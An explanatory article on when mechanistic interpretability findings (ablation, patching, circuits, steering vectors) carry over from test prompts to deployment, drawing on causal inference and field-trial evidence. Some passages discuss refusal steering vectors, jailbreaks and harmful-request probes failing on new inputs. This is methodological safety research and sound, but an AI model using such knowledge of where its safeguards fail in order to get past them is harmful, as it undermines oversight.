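# When mechanistic findings about a model carry over from test inputs to deployment

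## Mechanistic findings, test inputs and deployment inputs

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network gets from its input to its output. Researchers record the numbers the network computes along the way, change some of them, and observe what happens to the output. A mechanistic finding is a claim about how the model produces a behaviour, based on examining or altering its internals. For example, a finding might be that a few specific components in a language model determine which of two names comes next in a sentence.

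The test distribution is the set of inputs used in such an experiment, with their frequencies. The deployment distribution is the set of inputs the model receives once people are using it, with their frequencies. The two are often quite different, since test prompts tend to be short and built from templates while users write whatever they want. Transporting a finding means deriving from it a claim about the deployment distribution, under stated assumptions. The term comes from causal inference, the statistical study of cause and effect, where the usual concern is whether the result of a medical trial in one population holds for another.

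### Looking inside a network and changing it

A neural network is a long calculation that runs in steps, the layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another, and the numbers between input and output are the activations. The constants in the calculation are the weights. Training sets them, and afterwards they normally stay fixed. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes a small network as

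H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂),

where X is the input, H₁ and H₂ are the activations of two hidden layers, and Y is the output. If X is a picture of a handwritten digit, Y is a list of ten scores, one for each digit.

Most language models are transformers, which take in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and give every possible next token a score, called a logit. Each layer adds to a running total. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) writes the total after layer l as zˡ = zˡ⁻¹ + aˡ + mˡ. Here aˡ comes from the layer's attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and mˡ comes from the MLP, a small network that works on one position at a time.

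Ablation means replacing a component's output with something uninformative and letting the rest of the computation run. The simplest replacement is zeros, but McGrath and colleagues replaced one layer's output with its output on a different prompt. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" and measured how much the ablation lowered the logit of the model's first-choice answer. A large drop means that the layer mattered for that prompt, but a small drop is harder to interpret because they also found that a later attention layer often compensated for part of the ablated layer's effect.

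Activation patching is a more targeted version that takes the replacement from a carefully matched second input. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs the Colosseum prompt again, but with the activation at one layer and one position copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output moves towards "Paris", that activation carried enough of the difference between the two prompts to shift the answer. The direction of copying determines what is tested. Restoring a normal activation in a spoiled run tests whether the component is sufficient for the behaviour, while spoiling it in a normal run tests whether it is necessary (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, 2026).

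A circuit is a set of components, and connections between them, that accounts for a behaviour. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, use a standard example, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the model should continue with "Mary". A circuit for this task is a small part of the network that still favours "Mary" over "John" when the experimenter ablates everything else. The usual grade is faithfulness:

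(m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full model) − m(empty)),

where m is the gap between the logits of the right and the wrong name, and "empty" is the baseline with no circuit left in place. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the full model's preference, and 0 means that it does no better than the baseline.

A linear probe is a weighted sum of a model's activations, fitted to predict some label without changing the model. One experiment in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) used probes on the activations of BERT, an older language model, to predict whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. A probe's success shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. On this task, probes fitted to BERT networks with random weights did about as well as those fitted to trained BERT.

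A steering vector is used to change a model's activations rather than read them. The experimenter adds a direction v to the activations h at some layer, so that h becomes h + αv, where α sets the strength. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal as its running example, where adding the right v makes a model more likely to refuse a request.

The last tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a list of activations as a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero. Each entry is a feature, and researchers hope that each one stands for something a person can name. The best-known feature comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic, and responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a write-up of work from 2024, reports a basic check on that label using the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article on the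 bridge in several languages. In every example, this feature had the highest average activation of any feature.

### A network is a causal model with known functions

Ablation, patching and steering all force an internal quantity to a new value. Causal inference describes such interventions exactly, using structural causal models. A structural causal model consists of exogenous variables U, whose values come from outside the model; endogenous variables V, whose values are determined inside it; a set F of functions that compute each endogenous variable from other variables; and a probability distribution P(u) over the exogenous variables. P(u), called the background distribution, gives the frequency of each set of outside conditions.

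An intervention, do(Z = z′), replaces the function that normally computes Z with the constant z′ and leaves every other function unchanged. This differs from observing that Z equals z′. In Joshi and colleagues' refusal example, a probe shows that p(refusal | h) differs from p(refusal), which means that knowing the activations h helps predict a refusal. But an earlier layer could cause both h and the refusal, with h itself having no effect on the refusal. Comparing p(refusal | do(h)) with p(refusal) rules this out because the experimenter, not the earlier layer, has set h.

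A network with fixed weights fits the definition. The input is the exogenous variable, the activations and output are the endogenous variables, and the layers are the functions. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) describes this correspondence for simple networks, where the weights, the biases (constants that each layer adds) and the fixed nonlinear step in each layer determine every function completely, with no noise. If a chatbot picks its next word at random, the random draw is another exogenous variable.

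Anyone who has a network's weights can compute the exact effect of any intervention on any input. Scientists can almost never do this for the systems they study. For example, no one can write down the function that leads from a drug to a patient's blood pressure. But several billion weights explain very little, even though they predict the output perfectly, so researchers look for a causal account, which is a far smaller causal model said to describe how the network gets from input to output on some task.

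The weights determine the causal model's functions but not its background distribution. *The Dead Salmons* defines the causal model as the pair of a network and an input distribution, so the same network on other inputs is, strictly, a different causal model with the same functions. A toy network from the same work shows how this can change a measured effect. The input X is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Two internal units copy it, A = X and B = X, and the output Y is 1 if either unit is 1. Without intervention, Y = X. Under do(A = 1), Y is always 1, so the intervention changes the output only when X = 0, and its average effect on Y is 1 − p. If p is 0.1 in the test distribution, the experimenter measures an average effect of 0.9 and correctly reports that A has strong control over the output. The effect falls to 0.1 in deployment if p is 0.9 there.

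### Internal validity, external validity and two ways of going further

Methodologists distinguish internal validity, which is whether an experiment's conclusion is right for its own setting, from external validity, which is whether the conclusion holds elsewhere. Even a perfectly run drug trial on college students may mislead a doctor whose patients are eighty. A finding about a network needs internal validity before it can carry over to other inputs. A patching experiment with a badly matched second prompt has a problem with internal validity, and so does an ablation that looks harmless only because another layer compensated.

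Extending a sound result beyond its sample can mean two different things. One is generalising from a sample to the population it was drawn from, for instance from 500 prompts to all the prompts that the same template could generate. The uncertainty here is sampling error, which more data reduces. For a score between 0 and 1 and independently drawn inputs, Asiaee gives the number of runs needed to estimate the average score to within ε, with confidence 1 − δ, as n ≥ log(2/δ) / (2ε²). At 95% confidence, an error of at most 0.05 requires 738 runs, and an error of at most 0.01 requires 18,445.

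The other is transporting the result to a different population, which the formula does not help with. Testing a million more students would give a very precise estimate of the drug's effect on students. Applying that estimate to the eighty-year-olds also requires some claim about how the two groups differ and whether the difference matters to the drug's effect. Selection diagrams, described later, are a way of writing down such claims. In the toy network, a larger sample from the test distribution would only have given a more precise estimate of the same effect, 0.9.

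### Why identical weights are not enough

Mechanistic findings can fail to carry over to deployment even when the deployed model is identical to the one studied in the laboratory. One reason, shown by the toy network, is that an average effect depends on the mix of inputs. Another is that the model can use different parts of its network for different inputs, so a circuit found on one set of prompts can leave out parts the model relies on for another.

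Rai and his co-authors measured how often this happens. They took four tasks that circuit researchers often study and wrote 32 variants of them, changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter but not the task itself. In three language models, they found a circuit for each variant the model could handle, then tested it on the prompts of a related variant. Circuits transferred in both directions for only 43 of 136 pairs of variants, in one direction for 86, and in neither for 7. One task gives the model a list such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and asks what a given box contains. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on prompts that asked about the first item had a faithfulness of 0.93 on such prompts, but 0.27 on prompts that asked about the eighth.

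Bayat Makou and colleagues found evidence on the other side. They varied only how common the prompt's tokens were, on a task that requires the model to copy a token from earlier in the text. They extracted 75 circuits from five models, and the circuits for rare and common tokens looked different. Yet the connections found only in one frequency band's circuits also worked on the other bands, and in all but the smallest model, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Apparently the computation was the same throughout, and the search procedure had returned different circuits for it. So a change in a circuit's appearance is weak evidence that a finding has failed. Rai and colleagues' result is harder to explain this way, because they tested whether each circuit still worked on the other prompts, not whether it looked similar. The two studies also agree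 where they overlap, since Rai's sequence-completion task also involves copying, and all nine pairs transferred both ways on it. Whether a change of inputs matters seems to depend on the task and on the change.

A finding can also fail in deployment because its description was true only of the test inputs. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a model that translates English into Spanish, where "the doctor" must be either masculine or feminine. In their toy data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that triggers the masculine form could be responding to either "doctor" or "male", and no experiment on those data can distinguish the two. Someone who picked the first reading would call the model biased. The two readings make different predictions once the inputs include female doctors and male nurses, so they cannot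 both be right.

### When rerunning the experiment is enough

If researchers can sample deployment inputs, they can rerun the intervention on them. They then measure the effect in deployment, subject only to sampling error, and need no assumptions about how the test and deployment distributions differ. In Asiaee's terms, every interventional score is an average over a declared input distribution, and researchers can declare the deployment distribution.

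Retesting a finding on new inputs can also take few prompts. Asiaee tested a 13-head circuit for the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model, by patching those heads from normal prompts into corrupted ones. With a method that exploits the low variance in the scores, 102 sampled prompts were enough to certify that the circuit restored at least 90% of the normal behaviour on average. A cruder method needed 1,875. In medicine, by contrast, repeating a trial in each new population takes years.

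A log of user prompts is not enough to rerun a patching experiment, because patching needs a matching prompt for each input, as when a prompt about the Eiffel Tower is paired with one about the Colosseum. A rambling message from a real user has no obvious match. Ablation and steering are easier to repeat on arbitrary user inputs.

Transport is for cases where rerunning the experiment on deployment inputs is impossible or insufficient. A developer deciding whether to release a model cannot sample next year's prompts, which may include attacks that nobody has invented yet. An outside auditor may have the weights but no right to read users' conversations. Dangerous requests may also be rare. If they make up one input in a million, it takes about three million random draws to have a 95% chance of seeing even one, and measuring an effect requires many of them. When there are too many inputs to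 examine, a few hundred runs are enough to estimate an average, but sampling cannot show that a safeguard works on every input, or on every input of some kind.

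## Stating a finding precisely enough to transport it

"This circuit completes the sentence with the right name" is a typical way to report a mechanistic finding, but it is too vague to transport. It leaves open which sentences the researcher tried, what the researcher did to the circuit, how the output was scored, and whether the result held for every sentence or only on average. Settling these points turns the claim into an estimand, which is the exact quantity the claim is about. For an intervention on a set of components S, a common estimand is

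τ = E_{x∼P} [ m(x; do(h_S = r)) − m(x) ],

where P is the distribution of inputs, h_S is the activations of the components, r is the values the experimenter puts in their place, m is the score of the output, and E is the average over inputs. In the Mary-and-John task, P might be all the prompts that one template can generate, S might be 13 attention heads, r might be those heads' activations on a prompt with other names, and m might be the gap between the logits of the right and the wrong name. Changing any of these gives a different quantity, which may have a different value.

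An average can hide large effects on individual inputs. Hernán and Robins (2024), in *Causal Inference*, give the example of 20 patients for whom heart transplants have no average effect, since half would die if all of them had transplants and half would die if none did. But a transplant raises the risk of death from 0.4 to 0.6 among the women and lowers it from 0.6 to 0.4 among the men. If a fraction w of the patients are women, the average effect is 0.4w − 0.2, so transplants would do net harm in a population that was three-quarters women. Sex is an effect modifier, a feature on which the size or sign of the effect depends. Similarly, an attention head could appear to have no effect if ablating it helped on half the test prompts and hurt on the other half. A claim about every input, such as that a safeguard never fails, therefore concerns a different estimand from any average.

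Whether a feature modifies an effect also depends on the score. In another of the textbook's examples, a treatment raises the risk of death from 0.8 to 0.9 in one group and from 0.1 to 0.2 in another. The difference is 0.1 in both groups, but the ratio is about 1.1 in one and 2 in the other. The same can happen with logits and probabilities. Suppose a model is choosing between two names and an intervention adds 1 to the gap between their logits. On a prompt where the gap was 0, the probability of the favoured name rises from 0.50 to 0.73. On a prompt where it was 3, the probability rises only from 0.95 to 0.98. The effect is the same in logits, but about eight times larger in probability on the first prompt.

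### Four ways in which deployment can differ

Egami and Hartman (2023), in *Elements of External Validity*, divide external validity into four dimensions: units, treatments, outcomes and contexts. They write the effect in an experiment as

E_P [ Y(T = 1, c) − Y(T = 0, c) ]

and the effect that someone wants to know as

E_{P\*} [ Y\*(T\* = 1, c\*) − Y\*(T\* = 0, c\*) ].

P is the population, T the treatment, Y the outcome and c the context, and a star marks the version that matters in the target setting. One of their examples is a 2015 field experiment in Miami, in which a ten-minute doorstep conversation reduced voters' prejudice against transgender people for three months. The table lists what could differ if a campaign repeated the experiment elsewhere, along with a counterpart for neural networks.

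| Dimension | Canvassing experiment | Neural network | What must hold for the effect to carry over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | Which voters take part | Which prompts the model receives | Given the measured features of a unit, its effect is unrelated to whether it was in the experiment |
| Treatments | Who trains the canvassers | Zero or mean ablation; the strength of a steering vector | Both versions have the same average effect |
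| Outcomes | Survey answers soon afterwards or years later | The logit of a refusal's first word, or the harmfulness of the whole reply | The average effect on both outcomes is the same |
| Contexts | City and year | System prompt, available tools, sampling settings | The context matters only through features that researchers have measured |

Most papers report results at a single ablation strength, usually full ablation, according to Mechanistic Validity's *External Validity* (2026), a proposed set of standards for interpretability claims. It calls for at least five strengths, partly because strong ablation can activate backup components, so that the effect shrinks as the intervention gets stronger. It also calls for the effect to fall by no more than 30% across at least two variants of the prompt. That threshold is a convention, and passing it on two paraphrases is weak evidence that the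 effect will hold on the prompts users write.

A feature can belong to the units in one experiment and to the context in another. If some test prompts are in English and others in French, language is a feature of the units, and a researcher can reweight the results to match the mix of languages in deployment. If every test prompt is in English, language is part of the context, and reweighting cannot show the effect in French.

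Contexts are hard to account for because experiments usually cover few of them. In *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity*, Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong (2026) try to predict the effect of microcredit on household revenues in Bosnia from trials in six other countries. Six countries give at most five independent comparisons, but the analysis has nine terms for features such as interest rates and loan sizes. The trials therefore leave at least four combinations of those terms undetermined, however many households each one enrols.

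One of their small examples, adapted here to a network, shows what this means for prediction. Suppose a steering vector's effect on the refusal rate depends on the length of the system prompt and the number of earlier turns, and the two contributions add up. The vector raises refusals by 10 percentage points in a baseline context, and by 22 points where both features are one unit higher. Together the features add 12 points, but the data don't show how much each one adds. The researcher can still predict the effect where both are two units higher, at 10 + 24 = 34 points. Where only the system prompt is one unit longer, the effect could be anything. If the researcher assumes that neither feature changes the effect by more than 10 points per unit, it must lie between 12 and 20 points. Even this range relies on the contributions adding up, and two contexts are too few to check that.

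### Transporting the sign or the size

Egami and Hartman also distinguish between generalising the size of an effect and generalising only its sign. A campaign weighing costs against benefits needs the size, whereas many theories predict only a direction. Generalising the sign requires weaker assumptions, so the sign can sometimes carry over when the size does not.

The sign of an average effect carries over to a new mix of inputs if the effect has the same sign for every kind of input in the mix. For example, if ablating a component lowers the score on each kind, it lowers the average under any mix of those kinds. The effect could still have a different sign on a new kind of input. In the toy network from the previous section, the average effect, 1 − p, varies with the inputs but can never be negative. In the transplant example, even the sign depends on the share of women.

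Researchers can look for such reversals by deliberately varying the conditions. Egami and Hartman cite a study of how voters excuse or credit their party for economic news, which ran four survey experiments across the United States and Denmark. A researcher studying a refusal direction could repeat the intervention with other templates, languages and system prompts, and check the sign of the effect in each. Knowing the sign may be enough to choose which component to study next, but a developer who relies on a steering vector to keep harmful replies below some rate needs to know the size of the effect.

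### What each kind of evidence supports

An estimand also specifies what kind of causal question the claim answers. The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts such questions onto a three-rung ladder: association, intervention and counterfactual. Joshi and colleagues apply this ladder to refusal.

A probe can show an association, such as that refusal is decodable from a layer, but not that the layer computes it. Ablation, patching and steering are interventions. If replacing the layer's activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher can claim that intervening there changes refusals under the tested conditions. The result does not justify calling the layer "the refusal mechanism", since other components might have the same effect, nor does it show that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals). A counterfactual question concerns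 a single case, such as what change to the activations would have made the model refuse a particular jailbreak that succeeded. The answer holds for that run, and extending it to other prompts requires a causal model.

Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. The standard way to evaluate such a claim is to infer the background conditions of the observed case, change the variable of interest, and recompute the outcome with the background held fixed. Their view seems too pessimistic for raw activations, because an experimenter who has the weights can record a run's input and random draws, then rerun the model with only the activation of interest changed. Their concern does hold for claims about concepts, such as what the model would have done had it not recognised a request as harmful, because nobody knows exactly which activations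 to change. A claim on a higher rung does not necessarily cover more inputs. A counterfactual about one prompt covers only that prompt, so a claim has to specify its input distribution as well as its rung.

Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers to see how often the wording goes beyond the evidence. For each claim, they compared the rung of the method with the rung suggested by the wording. They counted "is decodable from" as association, "mediates" as intervention, and "encodes" or "the circuit" as counterfactual. In 53.5% of the claims with valid scores, the wording suggested a higher rung than the method could reach. The figure falls to 47% if definite articles and conventional verbs don't count against a paper.

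These numbers are less reliable than that narrow range suggests. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, made the main annotations under human oversight, and seven models, including a second run of Opus 4.5, then classified the same claims. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement on the rung of the wording was 0.56, below the 0.6 threshold the team had set in advance. Agreement on the methods was 0.66. The share of claims classified as overstated ranged from 34% to 66% depending on the model. One problem is that the verbs have no settled meaning. The annotation guide treats "encodes" as counterfactual, while a checklist in the same work lists "X encodes Y" as an associational claim. The pilot is decent evidence that readers could take many claims too strongly, but it does not measure how many findings are wrong or would fail on other inputs.

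Some researchers doubt that interpretability needs this much causal precision. Nanda and colleagues argued in 2025 that methods should be judged by how well they do on proxy tasks, chosen so that success would mean progress towards the ultimate goal. By this standard, a probe that catches harmful requests is useful, whatever it detects inside the model. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy is informative only if it depends on something that also holds beyond the proxy's inputs. They point to probes built on sparse autoencoders, which failed when the distribution of inputs changed.

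The reply is right that a proxy score must also be shown to carry over to deployment, but that doesn't mean a pragmatist must identify the model's true internal variables. A pragmatist who can sample deployment inputs can test the probe on them, so the argument for understanding the mechanism is much stronger when those inputs are unavailable. In both cases, the pragmatist still has to say which outcome the proxy stands for and on which inputs.

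### When the test data supply the intervention

The formula for τ contains a replacement value r. Zero ablation sets r to zero, but most other ablations take it from data. Mean ablation uses the component's average activation over a set of reference prompts, and resample ablation uses its activation on another prompt, called the donor. Researchers usually take the reference prompts from the test distribution, so changing the distribution can change the intervention as well as the inputs.

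Suppose a component adds its activation directly to the logit of the right answer, and its average activation is 1 on test prompts and 3 on deployment prompts. On an input where the activation is 4, mean ablation lowers the logit by 3 if it uses the test average and by 1 if it uses the deployment average. The effect is three times as large with the test average, even though the weights, the input and the name of the method are the same.

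Writing R for the distribution of replacement values makes the dependence visible:

τ(P, R) = E_{x∼P} E_{r∼R} [ m(x; do(h_S = r)) − m(x) ].

Let R be the replacements computed from the test prompts and R\* those computed from deployment prompts. The test result is τ(P, R). Researchers who move to deployment inputs P\* but keep the old replacements measure τ(P\*, R), and any change is due to the inputs. If they also recompute the replacements, they measure τ(P\*, R\*), and a change could come from the inputs, the replacements or both. Either may be worth knowing, but a report has to state which one it gives. Zero ablation avoids the choice because the replacement is always zero, but zero may be far from any value the component normally takes.

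Epidemiologists call this the problem of multiple versions of treatment. VanderWeele and Hernan (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, use the example of an operation that any of three surgeons might perform. They write a patient's outcome as Y(a, k), where a is the treatment and k is the version, in this case the surgeon. If Y(a, k) is the same for every k, the version can be ignored. If not, the average effect of "surgery" depends on which surgeons operate, and a hospital with different surgeons may get a different result. The version can also matter for one outcome and not for another.

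The same problem arises when one label covers several conditions. *Metabolic syndrome and liver fibrosis in nondiabetic MASLD* counts people as exposed if they have at least three of five metabolic abnormalities, a criterion that 16 combinations meet. Its estimate averages over the combinations in the sample, so it will not transport unchanged to a population with a different mix, a limitation noted in the paper.

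Resample ablation replaces a model's activations with those from a donor prompt. Different donor prompts create different versions of the intervention, just as different surgeons perform different versions of an operation. A researcher can treat each version as a separate treatment, or fix the distribution of versions and make it part of the estimand. Medical records often omit the version a patient received, but interpretability researchers choose the donor prompts themselves, so they can publish and reuse them.

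The choice of replacement affects which circuit looks best, as well as how large an effect appears. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of circuits of equal size. They scored each circuit's faithfulness by replacing everything outside it and measuring how closely its output probabilities matched the full model's. They then measured its behaviour on 100 new prompts, in most tasks as the share of its answers that agreed with the full model's. They used resample ablation on circuits that four automated search methods found for four tasks in pretrained language models. The circuit with the higher faithfulness score had the worse behaviour in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the search method.

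Many of those reversals were small: the favoured circuit was worse by only about one to two percentage points on average, which is close to a tie with 100 test prompts. Some disagreement is also unsurprising because matching probabilities and matching answers are different outcomes. Changing the replacement had a much larger effect. For a task in which the model must complete a year with a later one, the researchers made variants of a known circuit by swapping components in and out. The worse variant scored higher on faithfulness in 4.4% of pairs with resampling and in 53.4% with zeros. In the reversals with zeros, the favoured circuit did about 25 points worse on average. The circuits and their behavioural scores were the same throughout, so only the replacement could have changed the ranking.

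Geng and colleagues attribute the reversals to "context distortion", in which the components that remain in the circuit receive unusual inputs from the replaced ones. They tested this on 100 reversals that had persisted on new prompts. When they restored some of the full model's own signals outside the circuits, the better circuit ranked higher on faithfulness in 96 of the 100 cases. They tried up to 50 sets of signals per case and counted a case as repaired if any set worked on both the original and the new prompts. The replaced signals can therefore produce a wrong ranking, but the test does not establish how much of the overall error rate they explain.

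Like the faithfulness scores, the behavioural measure depends on the donor prompts, because Geng and colleagues computed both with resample ablation. So "better" means better when the donors come from those test prompts. Donors from deployment prompts could change the behavioural ranking as well as the faithfulness scores.

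## Listing what the effect depends on: lessons from field trials

An estimand states which effect a claim is about. Whether the same effect will appear elsewhere depends on whether the conditions it needs are present there. Much of what researchers know about this comes from field trials, which test programmes such as cash grants or extra teachers in real villages and schools.

In a randomised trial, researchers use chance to decide who gets a treatment, then compare the average outcomes of the treated and untreated groups. Deaton and Cartwright (2018), in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials*, point out that this takes very little prior knowledge. Researchers need not know what else affects the outcome, because chance balances the other causes between the groups, at least on average over many repetitions. But they also learn little about those causes from the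 trial, so although a sound trial gives good evidence that the treatment worked among the participants, predicting that it will work for anyone else takes further evidence.

### Support factors and the average effect

A television left on can burn down a house, but only if the wiring is faulty, something flammable is nearby, and so on. Cartwright calls such conditions support factors: they must be in place for a cause to produce its effect. She and Deaton write the outcome for person i as

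Yᵢ = θ(wᵢ)Tᵢ + Σⱼ γⱼxᵢⱼ.

Tᵢ is 1 if the person gets the treatment and 0 if not, wᵢ lists the person's support factors, and θ(wᵢ) is the effect of the treatment on someone with those factors. The sum represents the other causes of the outcome. The average effect is the average of θ(wᵢ), so it is the same in two populations only if θ(wᵢ) has the same average in both.

Suppose a cash payment raises school attendance by 20 percentage points among children who live near a school and has no effect on other children. In a district where 80% of children live near a school, a trial will find an average effect of 16 points. In a district where only 20% do, the average effect will be 4 points. Researchers who applied the trial's average to the second district would predict four times the true effect. They could predict it correctly if they knew how the effect depends on living near a school and counted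 the children there who do.

Real cash programmes depend on more conditions. Conditional cash transfers pay families who, for example, send their children to school or to a clinic. Deaton and Cartwright note that for these programmes to work, parents must want the money and not object too strongly to schooling or vaccination, schools and clinics must be close and well enough staffed, and the agency in charge must care about the families. Many countries meet these conditions, which explains why the programmes often succeed. The direction of their effect on attendance has carried over far better than its size. In a collection of 29 estimates, 25 had the expected sign, but the estimates ranged from −8 to +38 percentage points.

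Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie turned this into advice for policymakers in their 2012 book *Evidence-Based Policy*. A successful trial shows that a programme played a causal role in one place. To predict success in another place, policymakers also need to know that the programme can play the same role there and that the support factors it needs are present. Whether it can play the same role depends on the causal principle, the rule that connects the cause and its support factors to the outcome, and this principle can be very local. Cartwright and Hardie imagine a Rube Goldberg machine, a needlessly complicated contraption, in which flying a kite sharpens a pencil. A trial on that machine would find a large and reliable effect, but no adjustment for wind speed would make the result apply to a house without the machine.

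Repeating a trial doesn't help if every repetition shares the same unnoticed support factor. Deaton and Cartwright borrow Bertrand Russell's example of a chicken who learns that the farmer's arrival each morning means food. At Christmas, he wrings her neck. A randomised trial on the earlier mornings would have supported the chicken's conclusion, but to predict what happened at Christmas she needed to know why the farmer was feeding her.

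### Contract teachers in Kenya

The organisation that runs a programme can be a support factor. Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, tested this with contract teachers, who work for a fixed term at less than a civil servant's pay. Earlier trials in Kenya and India had found that such teachers improved pupils' learning, and the Kenyan government was planning to hire them nationwide. The researchers randomly divided 192 state primary schools into three groups of 64. One group got no extra teacher. Schools in the other two could each hire one on identical contract terms, with the charity World Vision running the programme in one group and the government running it in the other.

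Bold and colleagues adjusted for the schools' earlier test scores and found that, after 17 months, the charity's programme had raised scores by 0.18 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 57th. The government's programme had raised them by 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero.

The contrast is less certain than it looks from those two numbers. Without the adjustment, the gains were almost the same, at 0.15 and 0.12. The adjustment is reasonable because the government's schools happened to start with higher scores, and a second method of adjustment gave a slightly larger gap. But the gap from the first method was significant only at the 10% level.

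J-PAL's *The Effect of a Contract Teacher Program Scale-up on Student Learning*, a summary by a research network that runs trials of anti-poverty programmes, describes several differences in how the charity and the government ran the scheme. Teachers were present 73% of the time in the charity's schools and 63% in the government's. Salaries arrived an average of two months late in the charity's schools and three months late in the government's, and monitors visited 96% of the charity's schools but 85% of the government's. During the trial, the government also hired 18,000 contract teachers nationwide, and the teachers' union demanded permanent jobs for them. Teachers in the government's group were less likely to believe that keeping their jobs depended on performance. For teachers who did not believe this, the contract lacked the incentive that was supposed to make it work, although its wording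 had not changed.

Bold and colleagues call their evidence on these explanations tentative. Only the late salaries, not the monitoring visits, had a significant link to smaller learning gains. Still, expanding a programme can remove a support factor that it needs, and a small pilot could easily miss this. The union's reaction is an example, because a few dozen extra teachers would hardly have provoked it.

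The researchers also varied the salary, who did the hiring, and whether the school's management committee was trained to oversee the teacher. The national programme left out this training. The best version under the government combined high pay, central hiring and training, and raised scores by 0.53 standard deviations. The same version without training had an estimated effect of −0.25, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Each estimate rests on four schools, so neither number is reliable. But the pattern suggests that some support factors work only in combination, and a researcher who varied them one at a time could miss that.

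### Nutrition in Tamil Nadu and Bangladesh

Households also supply support factors. *India's Tamil Nadu Nutrition Program* (Heaver, 2002) describes the state's programme as one of very few in the world to have reduced malnutrition on a large scale and over a long period. In the mid-1990s, Bangladesh modelled its Integrated Nutrition Program on it, aiming to cut severe malnutrition among children under two by 40% and moderate malnutrition by 25%. According to ENN, a nutrition charity, the Bangladeshi programme covered 61 sub-districts with about 16% of the rural population. It offered pregnant women weight monitoring, nutrition education, iron and folic acid, and extra food.

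The results in rural Bangladesh were disappointing, which Cartwright and Hardie attribute to who controlled the food. The programme taught mothers how to feed their children better, but men often did the shopping, and in many homes the mother-in-law decided who ate what. The approach that had worked in Tamil Nadu should therefore be described as educating whoever controls the child's food, not as educating mothers. In Tamil Nadu, that person was usually the mother.

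This explanation is plausible, but comparing two programmes in two countries cannot establish it. Heaver credits Tamil Nadu's success to careful analysis beforehand, strong political commitment and good village-level design, and Bangladesh could have differed in any of these. The case better supports Cartwright and Hardie's point about description, because a causal principle stated in terms of mothers fails where the same principle, stated in terms of who controls food, might hold.

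### Why early sites can mislead

Testing a programme in many places should reveal more of its support factors, provided that the places are typical. Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, checked this using trials run by Opower, an American company. Opower worked with electricity suppliers to send households letters comparing their energy use with their neighbours' and suggesting ways to save. By February 2013 it had run 111 randomised trials with 8.6 million households. Allcott used detailed data on 508,000 households at the first ten sites to predict the average saving at the next 101.

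The letters cut electricity use by 1.71% at the first ten sites but by only 1.26% at the later ones. Allcott adjusted the early results for differences between the households in two standard ways, which overpredicted the later savings by 0.41 and 0.66 percentage points. In a nationwide programme, errors of that size would have overstated the first year's savings by $560 million to $920 million.

The larger error shows that adjusting for a real effect modifier can make a prediction worse. Homes with electric heating saved about one percentage point more than other homes, and they made up 12% of households at the early sites but 36% at the later ones. Adjusting for this difference raised the predicted saving by about 0.24 percentage points, but the true saving at the later sites was lower than at the early ones. Other differences between the sites, which the household data did not capture,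 had lowered the saving by more than electric heating raised it.

Allcott found several of these differences among the suppliers. Those in richer and more environmentalist areas were more likely to adopt the programme, and their customers responded more strongly. For-profit suppliers tended to join later and got smaller savings. Many suppliers also started with their heaviest users, who had the most to save, and then expanded to others. Allcott calls this site-selection bias, meaning that a site's chance of taking part in a trial is related to the size of the effect there. All 111 trials could be free of internal bias, and the first ten could still be misleading about the rest. The supplier characteristics that Allcott could measure explained just under a third of the decline in the effect between earlier and later sites.

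A medical example in the same work shows how this can happen unintentionally. Two large trials in the 1990s tested surgery to clear a neck artery, admitting only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates. After the trials found that the operation worked, its use nearly doubled. Death rates were significantly higher at hospitals outside the trials, and drugs might have been the better choice for some patients there. The trials' admission rules had guaranteed a support factor, the surgeons' skill.

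Interpretability researchers also have reasons to start where results are likely to be good. Patching requires matched pairs of prompts, circuits are easier to find on tasks with one right answer, and there is little point in looking for a circuit on a task the model fails. Rai and colleagues, for instance, looked for circuits only on the variants of a task that the model could handle. These choices are sensible, but they make published circuits a selected sample, like Opower's first ten sites. Choosing some tasks at random from the intended range of use would help. In the Opower data, choosing sites at random improved predictions even when the number of sites was fairly small.

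### Comparing mechanisms without going round in a circle

If researchers know a support factor, they can measure how common it is in the new place and adjust the trial's result. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, argues that this deals with only one of three ways in which places can differ. A support factor can be more or less common. It can also act with a different strength, or the causal connection can be missing altogether. He writes the outcome as

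Y = c + bX + gWX + v,

where X is the treatment, W is the factor that modifies its effect, g says how strongly it does so, c is a constant, and v stands for everything else. Raising X by one unit changes Y by b + gW.

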